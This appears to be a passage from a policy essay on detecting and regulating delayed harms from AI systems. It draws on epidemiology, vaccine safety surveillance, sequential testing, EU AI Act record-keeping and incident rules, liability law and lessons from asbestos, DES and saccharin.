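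In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) suggests monitoring ordinary use instead. When a professional such as a doctor or a loan officer asks an AI system for advice, a second language model would score how well the advice fits official policy and the available evidence, and the record would show whether the professional overruled the advice. Monitoring would not depend on anyone suspecting a harm. The proposal is still a concept, and Tempest-Walters leaves it to later research to test whether the scores predict real outcomes. Advice that fits current policy and evidence but harms people two years later would still score well.

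### Why a rising count may not mean a rising risk

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If use triples and press interest doubles the share recorded, the count rises sixfold although the system is no more dangerous than before.

In a study of chatbots and self-harm in the United States, Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading incident counts can be. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

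They then estimated how often chatbots responded harmfully when people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, counting a response as harmful if it encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the number of these conversations rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million. The share of conversations with a harmful response therefore fell from about 60% to 33%.

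These estimates are rough. They assume that 0.15% of every chatbot's users had such conversations in both years, which is OpenAI's figure for one week in 2025. They also rely on OpenAI's tests of how its models respond, which used deliberately difficult conversations, so the true share of bad responses may be lower. After allowing for such errors, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the other 32% of their simulations, the trend was too unclear to classify.

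Today's cases of a delayed harm come from people who used the system one latency period ago, so the rate should be calculated using the number of users at that time. If use has grown since then, dividing by today's users underestimates the risk.

### Estimating the reports still to come

Recent counts are too low because some reports have not arrived yet. Epidemiologists correct for this with nowcasting, which in its simplest form is one division:

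estimated incidents = reports received so far / share that normally arrives in that time

If 25% of incident reports normally arrive within a quarter, and 40 incidents from last quarter are on file, then about 160 occurred and about 120 have yet to be reported.

The estimate depends heavily on the share. It should be 200 if the share is 20% and 100 if the share is 40%. The share can also change. When journalists take an interest in a topic, reports arrive sooner, so a nowcast based on the old share will be too high.

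Nowcasting corrects for reporting delay, the time between when a harm becomes observable and when someone reports it. It does not correct for latency, the time before the harm becomes observable. It divides the number of reports received so far by the share expected to have arrived by now, such as 25%. That share is estimated from how long people took to report past harms that they could already see. Suppose that use of AI last quarter caused 1,000 harms that nobody will be able to observe for two years. Those harms have produced no reports, so they add nothing to the estimate, because zero divided by 25% is zero.

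Epidemiologists can scale up the number of known cases in a similar way to account for latency, if they know how latency varies and some cases have already surfaced. In the earlier example, where use doubled every six months and latency was 24 months, there were about 16 harms in total for each visible one. For a new kind of harm, they would have no cases to scale up and wouldn't know the latency.

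### Driverless cars and deepfakes

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried these corrections on 75 driverless-car incidents and 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database. The driverless-car incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported. Since 2021, half of the deepfake incidents had been reported within about a day and 97.7% within four months.

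For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues scaled up the last four months of data, multiplying the most recent month by as much as five. At a multiplier of five, one extra report adds five incidents to the estimate. They note that capping the multiplier at five will leave the estimate too low if the true delays are longer than they appear. Before estimating the delays, they removed records with delays that were negative or longer than five years, typically 8% to 13% of the total. This removes wrong dates, but it would also remove a real incident that took six years to come to light.

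They then tried to sort each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. For cars they used a hidden Markov model. It assumes that the risk switches between a few unseen states, each with its own typical number of incidents, and estimates which state each month was in. The data were too thin for this model, since more than half of the months had no incidents and none had more than four. Abraham and colleagues say they used six states to match their six phases, not because the data supported six.

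For deepfakes, they looked for lasting shifts in the average after adjusting for Google searches and the popularity of deepfake software. They found a rise in March 2022 that lasted until the data ended in September 2025. The rise appeared under a wide range of settings, but there is no independent record of deepfakes to check it against.

Driverless cars have an official record because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues sorted the months into phases twice, once using the news-based database and once using the official reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting barely improved the agreement.

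In October 2023 a car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its service. Its collisions in official records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But average risk in the news-based database was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because the press was writing about Cruise.

Dividing the number of incidents by distance driven helped only a little. The database had 39 incidents over a period in which driverless cars covered 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell over time, but the fall could be due to chance, and some of the incidents happened in other states, whose miles weren't counted.

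Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should judge the phase, using the models as one input. To demonstrate this, they read the incident reports and picked out the main turning points in California, such as Cruise's arrival and departure. They had also analysed the official collision data, so this was not a blind test. They advise readers to treat their figures as a description of reporting, not as precise measurements of risk. Car crashes should be one of the easiest harms to track because they are sudden and visible, so news reports are likely to do worse with harms that develop over years.

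### Looking every week without too many false alarms

Vaccine safety researchers can search the health records of everyone who received a vaccine and compare the number of illnesses with the number expected, without waiting for someone to suspect the vaccine. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health care organisations, pioneered this approach, and the FDA's Sentinel system uses insurance claims and hospital records to monitor medicines in a similar way. More than half of the 18 vaccine studies covered by the review *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025) checked their data every week.

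Frequent checks cause false alarms. A test with a 5% error rate, repeated 50 times as data accumulate, will raise a false alarm about a third of the time. The usual remedy is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain. At each look, researchers compare the cases observed so far, O, with the number expected if the product is harmless, E:

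score = O × ln(O / E) − (O − E)

The score is zero if O is no higher than E. Researchers set an alarm threshold before they start, high enough to keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole study at 5%. In an older version of the test, described in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, they had to choose one increase in risk to test for. The maximised version uses whichever increase fits the data best.

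If the researchers plan to keep checking until they would expect 10 cases by chance, the alarm threshold is a score of about 3.5. When they would expect 4 cases by chance, 11 observed cases would raise an alarm, with a score of 4.1, but 10 would not, with a score of 3.2. A single test planned for that point would have needed only 9 cases, so checking early and repeatedly requires two more.

Researchers can also choose how to divide the 5% among their looks. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example with two looks, comparing the 28 days after a vaccination with the following 56 days. If the vaccine is harmless, a third of the cases should fall in the first 28 days. At the first look there are four cases, and the alarm sounds only if all four fall in those 28 days, which has a 1.2% chance of happening by accident. At the second look there are seven cases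 in total, and five in the first 28 days are enough. The total chance of a false alarm is 4.9%. Using more of the 5% at the first look would make an early alarm easier to reach but would require stronger evidence later. For a harm with a long latency, it makes sense to save nearly all of the 5% for later looks, because the harm can't appear in the early ones.

Records can also change after they are analyzed. If all four cases fell in the first 28 days and a hospital later corrects the date of one, moving it outside that period, only three remain. Chance alone would produce three or more 11% of the time, so the evidence for the alarm would be much weaker than it first seemed.

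A poor comparison group can distort surveillance results more than checking the data repeatedly. Schuemie and colleagues took 93 negative controls for a flu vaccine, which are outcomes it should not affect, such as a bruised toe, and checked whether they seemed more common after vaccination. Many of the estimates were badly wrong when the researchers compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year. Comparing different periods in the same people worked much better. Correcting for this kind of bias made more difference than correcting for repeated checks.

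*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a similar experience at the Vaccine Safety Datalink. In an early trial of the method, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had led the team to expect. This was probably because clinics had become better at recording seizures over the years.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, for example with a case-control study. Two-thirds of the 18 vaccine studies reported no such follow-up.

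### What would an AI version need?

| | Vaccines | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | New diagnoses within a set time after vaccination | New diagnoses, or poor results in unaided tests, whether or not anyone blames AI |
| Denominator | Vaccinated people and the time researchers follow them | Users' follow-up after the latency has passed, by model version and amount of use |
| Comparison group | Earlier years, or other periods in the same people | Similar people who start later or use AI very little |

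AI companies know who used which version, while hospitals, insurers and schools know what happened to people afterwards. To calculate a rate of harm, someone would have to link the two sets of records with users' permission.

Finding a baseline for comparison is harder for chatbots than for vaccines. Depression rates from before chatbots are a weak guide because diagnosis and much else have changed since. Comparing the same people at different times works for a vaccination given on a known day, but not for a chatbot that someone uses every day for years.

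Vaccine researchers also mostly look for harms that appear within weeks, and more than three-quarters of the 18 studies used two years of data or less. To find a late harm, researchers would have to ignore most of their data. Suppose they expect 80 cases of an illness among all users of a chatbot, but only 5 of those among users past a latency of 24 months. If the chatbot triples the risk after that point, there will be 15 cases in that group and 90 overall. The score is only 0.6 for all users, but it is 6.5 for users past the latency, well above the threshold.

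This test works only if the researchers' estimate of the latency is roughly correct. They could run it for latencies of 6, 12 and 24 months side by side, but the three tests would have to share the 5% allowance for false alarms, so each would need more cases to raise an alarm.

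## What should oversight require so that late harms are traced and acted on?

To study a harm that takes 24 months to appear, researchers need to know which AI system people were using 24 months earlier. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep usage logs for at least six months, so a company may have deleted that information 18 months before the harm appears.

### How long must AI companies keep records?

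The Act's strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or evaluate pupils. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's text of *Article 19* requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets the same rule for deployers, such as a school that uses an AI tutor.

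A regulator could argue that if a tutor's effects take a year to appear, the company should keep logs for longer than the six-month minimum. If a pupil uses the tutor for 24 months before a harm appears, a company that kept only the minimum would have logs from just the last six months. An analysis with a 12-month lag excludes those months, so researchers would have no usable exposure data.

The Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 18* requires providers to keep other documents, such as technical documentation and quality-management records, for 10 years after a system goes on the market. Each member state must also ensure that authorities can access them if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. These documents describe the system but not who used it, and the list doesn't include a copy of the model. The 10 years also start at release. If someone first uses a system in its seventh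 year and the harm takes five years to appear, the provider may already have thrown the documents away.

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring long follow-up. Providers must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, but the stated purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's technical requirements. An AI tutor could meet requirements for accuracy, documentation and supervision while its pupils forget how to do algebra. Some late harms will also appear only after the provider has retired the system.

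The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed many of these duties. The rules on logs and documents now start on 2 December 2027 for areas such as education and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, are in a different chapter from those rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, which the amendment did not change. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats both articles as applying to AI in regulated products from that date.

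But the amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the exemption leaves the monitoring and reporting duties with almost nothing to apply to before December 2027. This matters for late harm because the late effects of systems in use today will appear first.

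### Deadlines that start when someone notices

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule protects the evidence after a sudden failure, but the provider may have replaced the model long before anyone suspects a late harm.

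California and New York have set similar deadlines for developers of the most advanced models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. All these deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, so they don't apply to a harm that nobody connects with AI.

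SB 53 also covers only extreme events. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot made 1,000 people seriously ill over three years, each in a different household, their illnesses would probably not count as a single incident.

The European definition is broader. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains that, under the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents, an indirect causal link would be enough to require a report, such as when an AI system's incorrect medical analysis leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

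Many late harms, however, are visible only in groups. Suppose 600 users of a chatbot develop depression in a year, when 500 would have done so without it. The relative risk is 1.2, and the share of cases caused by the chatbot is:

(relative risk − 1) / relative risk = 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 17%

For any one patient, the chatbot is probably not the cause. A company could argue that none of the 600 cases requires a report, even though its product caused 100 of them.

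Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act fits this situation better. It requires a company to promptly tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance poses a substantial risk. A study can meet this test even if no victim has been identified. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to report a bad result from a long-run holdout, even if no user had complained.

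Such a rule needs enforcement. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how DuPont toxicologists noticed around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence. In 2005 it agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty to settle EPA claims that it had failed to report what it knew about one of these chemicals.

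The Digital Omnibus also limits when the EU's AI Office, which supervises many systems built by the makers of general-purpose models, can fine a company. It must do so within five years of an infringement, or of the end of a continuing one. If a company breaks a rule once and the harm takes six years to appear, the office can no longer fine it.

### Rules written for late harms

Since 1980, a US workplace rule, 29 CFR 1910.1020, has required employers to keep records of workers' exposure to toxic substances for at least 30 years. They must generally keep medical records for the length of a person's employment plus 30 years. Workers can see their own records, usually within 15 working days of asking. If an employer closes, it must pass the records to its successor, or tell current workers at least three months beforehand that they have a right to see them.

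An employer may keep a record of what each chemical was and where and when workers used it, instead of keeping the full safety sheet. For an AI system, the equivalent record would be the model version, the product it ran in and the dates of use.

Even 30 years can be too short, because mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, often takes longer to appear. The workplace rule also requires only that records be kept, not that anyone contact former workers and ask about their health.

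The FDA recommends active follow-up for gene therapies. In a trial around 2000, several children who received a gene therapy for a severe immune disorder developed leukaemia about three to six years later. FDA guidance from 2020 recommends watching patients for up to 15 years after treatment if the therapy inserts genes into their DNA or edits it, and for up to five years for some lower-risk therapies. Doctors examine patients at least once a year for the first five years. After that, a yearly call or questionnaire can be enough.

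A company with 100 million users can't examine them all, but it could follow a random sample. By the rule of three, following 3,000 people would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000. This works for an unusual harm that someone would recognise, but a common harm such as depression would require a comparison group.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, explicitly including software and AI. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has 10 years to claim after a product goes on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Within that limit, they must claim within three years of when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

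| Rule | When the clock starts | How long it runs | Covers a harm after 2 years? | Covers a harm after 20 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs | When the system creates the log | At least 6 months | No | No |
| AI Act documents | Release of the system | 10 years | If exposure came in the first 8 years | No |
| Incident reports in the EU, California and New York | When the company learns of the incident | 24 hours to 15 days | Only if someone connects it with AI | Only if someone connects it with AI |
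| US workplace exposure records | When the employer makes the record | At least 30 years | Yes | Yes |
| FDA gene therapy follow-up | Treatment | Up to 15 years | Yes | No |
| EU liability for latent injury | Release of the product | 25 years | If exposure came in the first 23 years | If exposure came in the first 5 years |

Under European rules, an injured person may be able to sue 20 years after release, but the provider can discard its technical documents after 10 years and its logs after six months.

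### What would investigators need?

A useful retention period starts at the exposure and covers every delay that follows:

retention period ≥ latency + reporting delay + time needed to identify the cause

In the tutoring case, the latency is about 12 months. The schools then need three months to send in their results, and it takes perhaps another six to work out which version was responsible. The school and the company would therefore have to keep records of use for at least 21 months. When nobody knows the latency, it is safer to assume the longest plausible one.

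The record must identify the model version because, as Parikh and colleagues point out, each update changes the exposure. A version number is useful only if it also changes when the company changes the system's hidden instructions, safety filters or memory, because each can alter the system's answers.

Investigators would also need the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that they could run it again after it was withdrawn. Suppose a family has kept a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion. Investigators could give the same messages 1,000 times each to the withdrawn model and the version before it. If the withdrawn model encouraged the delusion 300 times and the earlier version did so 20 times, the update would be a plausible cause of the encouragement. Investigators still would not know whether the replies made the person ill.

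To reproduce an old failure, investigators need the model's weights, the software around the model, and typical inputs from the time. Price notes that even an unchanged medical AI can perform differently as patients and treatments change. During the pandemic, for example, sepsis predictors became much less accurate because hospital patients had changed.

Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That would help investigators trace many harms, but not those that surface after a company has closed. A regulator could require developers to deposit a copy of the weights with an independent archive. Models whose weights are public are easy to preserve, but it is hard to trace who was exposed to them because anyone can run a copy without keeping logs.

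Finally, someone has to connect use with outcomes. Companies shouldn't receive their users' medical records, and hospitals have no need to see people's chats, so a third party could make the link:

1. The company sends a coded list of users who have agreed to take part, with the versions and dates of their use.
2. Hospitals or schools send outcomes for the same people, coded in the same way.
3. The third party matches the codes, then removes them.
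4. Approved researchers analyse the data on a secure system and take away only results for groups.

Many accounts won't match, because people use nicknames, share accounts or switch products. If those people differ in health from the rest, the results will be biased.

Researchers outside the company also need a right to use the data. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but the AI Act gives them no such right over AI systems in general. In California, members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't get them through an ordinary records request.

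### The privacy and cost objections

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. A 30-year archive of those conversations would tempt hackers, police forces and lawyers, and some people might stop asking for help if they knew it existed. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The company objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments. After about four months, OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats.

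Most studies of late harm can use a ledger instead of the conversations themselves. Each entry would list a user code, the model version, the date, the minutes of use and a broad purpose, such as schoolwork or companionship. A company could label the purpose automatically and then delete the text. Some labels would be wrong, and researchers could not check them against the deleted text. The company could limit this problem by keeping full conversations from a sample of volunteers.

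A ledger is still sensitive. Someone who knew when a person had used a chatbot might find that person in the coded data, and the companionship label alone could be embarrassing. Recording use by the week instead of the minute would make identifying people harder. The law could also restrict the ledger to health and safety research. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, so the case for a 30-year ledger is stronger for companion chatbots and tutors than for a spell checker.

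Storing records and old models is cheap. With one 100-byte entry per user per day, 10 years of records for 100 million users would take up about 36.5 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $730 a month. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would cost about $40 a month to store. Security, specialised hardware for running old models and staff to link the data would cost far more.

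In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman and Pencina (2025) are mainly concerned about the cost of overseeing medical AI. They warn that broad rules could delay life-saving devices and give rich hospitals an advantage over poor ones. They would monitor only devices whose outputs are unpredictable and whose errors could seriously hurt patients. Some of these devices would undergo their original tests again, at intervals that grow longer as the results stay stable. Hospitals would voluntarily share anonymised summaries through a common registry, and no one would send patient records to the manufacturer.

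This is a sensible way to find a device that has become less accurate. It works less well for late harm because a hospital's monthly summary won't capture an illness that appears three years later in another city. Lengthening the intervals also assumes that early stability predicts later stability. But concentrating on higher-risk products suits late harm well too. The EU has made a similar concession by letting smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documents, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

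### Who pays when a harm surfaces late?

The 25-year limit in the European directive applies only to personal injury, which includes medically recognised psychological harm but not weaker mathematics skills. The pupils in the tutoring case would therefore have no claim. The directive covers only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products fall under the 1985 directive, which has a flat 10-year limit. A substantial modification, which can be a software update, starts a new period for the modified product, so an injured person may need to show which version caused the harm.

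A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence is strongest against claims from the first people harmed by a new kind of product. The test is what science could have discovered, not what the company knew, so a company that avoids research is not protected if a known method would have revealed the harm.

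Proving the cause may be harder than meeting the deadline. Courts often require proof that a product more likely than not caused an injury, which generally means a relative risk above 2 if the only evidence is statistical. With a relative risk of 1.2, all 600 depressed users in the earlier example would lose their cases, and the company would pay nothing for the 100 illnesses it caused. A court could instead award each person 17% of their loss. The company would then pay roughly the right total, but most of the money would go to people the company hadn't harmed.

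Many daughters of women who took DES couldn't find out which company had made their mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed them to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it had not made the mother's pills. In New York, the time limit for suing ran from exposure and had expired before many daughters knew they were ill. The state changed the rule in 1986 and gave them a year to bring claims that had expired.

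Market share is a poor basis for dividing liability among AI companies. DES was the same chemical whoever made it, but two chatbots can differ greatly in how they respond to a person in crisis. A company with a careful product would have to pay for harm caused by a careless rival. Records of which version each person used would make it less necessary to rely on market share.

Insurance may not cover harms that appear late. A "claims-made" policy covers claims made while it is in force. If a company stops buying cover in 2029, the policy won't pay a claim made in 2031 unless the company has bought an extension. An "occurrence" policy covers injuries that happen during its term, whenever the claim is made, but it isn't obvious when a slow injury happens. In asbestos cases, some American courts chose the time of exposure and others chose the time when the disease appeared. One federal appeals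 court held liable every insurer whose policy was in force at any point from exposure until the disease appeared.

Lawmakers could require AI companies to buy insurance that continues after they close, or to pay into a compensation fund. The United States funds its vaccine injury programme with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. If an AI product harms 1 user in 10,000 and fair compensation is $100,000, the fund needs $10 per user. For a late harm, nobody knows the risk when people start using the product, so companies' first payments would be based on a guess. A fund that charged every company the same rate would also do little to reward careful ones. The European directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for people injured by companies that no longer exist.

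### Acting before the evidence is complete

*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* proposes that hospitals set thresholds at which monitoring leads to an investigation and then, if necessary, to restoring an earlier version and repairing the damage. The AI Act has fewer steps. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Under Article 73, authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of an incident report.

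Late harm calls for a wider range of responses, because the evidence may remain uncertain for years. Let q be the probability that a suspected harm is real. If it is, one month of unrestricted use will eventually cause 100 units of harm. The net gain from a response is:

q × harm prevented − benefit lost

The figures below are invented, but they show how the best response changes as the evidence grows.

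| Response | Harm prevented per month, if real | Benefit lost per month | Best when q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | 20 | 1 | 5% to 20% |
| Restrict use, for example to adults | 50 | 7 | 20% to 50% |
| Pause the product | 90 | 27 | 50% to 90% |
| Withdraw it | 100 | 36 | Above 90% |

This calculation counts the harm that this month's use will eventually cause. In the earlier example, use doubles every six months and harms take 24 months to appear, so a company that counted only the harms that became visible this month would estimate about 6 units instead of 100. It would see no reason even to warn people until q reached 80%.

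Stopping use can also do harm. A study by Do and colleagues found more expressions of anxiety on Reddit after companies changed or withdrew AI companions. Closing such a product to new users and helping existing ones leave gradually may be better than shutting it down suddenly. Limiting growth while outcomes are pending serves a similar purpose before anyone suspects a specific harm.

Overseers should choose the triggers for action before the data arrive. Otherwise, a company whose results look bad can argue for a different lag, outcome or comparison group. A plan might specify that if the alarm is triggered among people who started using the system more than 24 months earlier, the company must warn users within a week and stop enrolling children within a month. Independent researchers would start a case-control study at once. The plan should also state what evidence would end the restriction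 and what happens if the study is late.

A trigger must also account for the false alarms that come from testing many outcomes. A rule that withdrew a product after any test suggested harm would remove many harmless products. Overseers could demand stronger evidence from each test, or use the first alarm only to issue a warning and start a second study with new data.

#### Who should decide?

A company has the best data on its own product but also the most to lose from a warning. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recommends a division of labour from the "Red Book", a 1983 report by the US National Research Council. Under this division, scientists estimate the harm and how certain it is, and officials decide how much risk is acceptable. If the same people do both, they may adjust the estimate to justify a decision, or present a political choice as a scientific result.

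The division is hard to maintain because estimates depend on assumptions. The essay describes a long dispute over whether tiny doses of radiation carry a proportionally tiny risk or none. In May 2025 an American presidential order told the nuclear regulator to reconsider the assumption of proportional risk and adopt fixed limits, without citing new evidence. Assumptions about latency could play the same role for AI. An official who assumed that harms appear within six months could declare a product safe much sooner than one who assumed 24 months, without openly accepting more risk. The assumed latency should therefore be public, along with the results under several alternatives.

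The consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected that refining risk estimates could become a permanent excuse for delay. A deadline would help prevent this. If scientists hadn't reached a conclusion by then, a restriction chosen in advance would take effect or remain in place, and officials would have to publicly justify lifting it.

### Ignored warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects cases in which governments acted too late, including asbestos and DES. A British factory inspector described the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last types until 1999. The first volume cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, when its link to mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 deaths.

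These histories show how much damage delay can do, and that the first warning often came decades before proof. They can't show how often early warnings are right, because the agency chose most of the cases knowing that the harm was real and would rarely have included a warning about a harmless product.

In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner try to answer this objection. They examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms, and judged that only four were clear examples of unnecessary regulation. In many of the others, the risk was real or still in dispute, or no one had regulated it. This is useful evidence against the claim that regulators constantly overreact. But the cases came from published arguments, so they aren't a random sample of warnings, and a sceptic might have classified the disputed ones differently.

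False alarms can also do harm, and so can badly worded warnings about real risks. In 1995 British regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The increase was from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. A warning about a chatbot should therefore give the number of people affected as well as the relative risk.

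The Delaney Clause, passed by the US Congress in 1958, gave regulators no discretion over food additives shown to cause cancer in people or animals. They could not approve such an additive at any dose. Critics said that the rats in such studies received unrealistic doses and that the law ignored how small the human risk might be. Public health advocates replied that better tests were revealing harms that had always been there. Both arguments apply to AI. As studies of users grow larger, they will detect smaller effects, so a rule that bans any detectable harm will become stricter every year even if no one decides to tighten it.

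Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, was one of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban it after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban, required a warning label and asked for more research. Scientists later found that the tumours came from a process in rats that doesn't apply to people, and Congress removed the label requirement in 2000. The label was a modest response to weak evidence and was easy to reverse. But if saccharin had caused cancer in people, millions would have kept consuming it during those 23 years.
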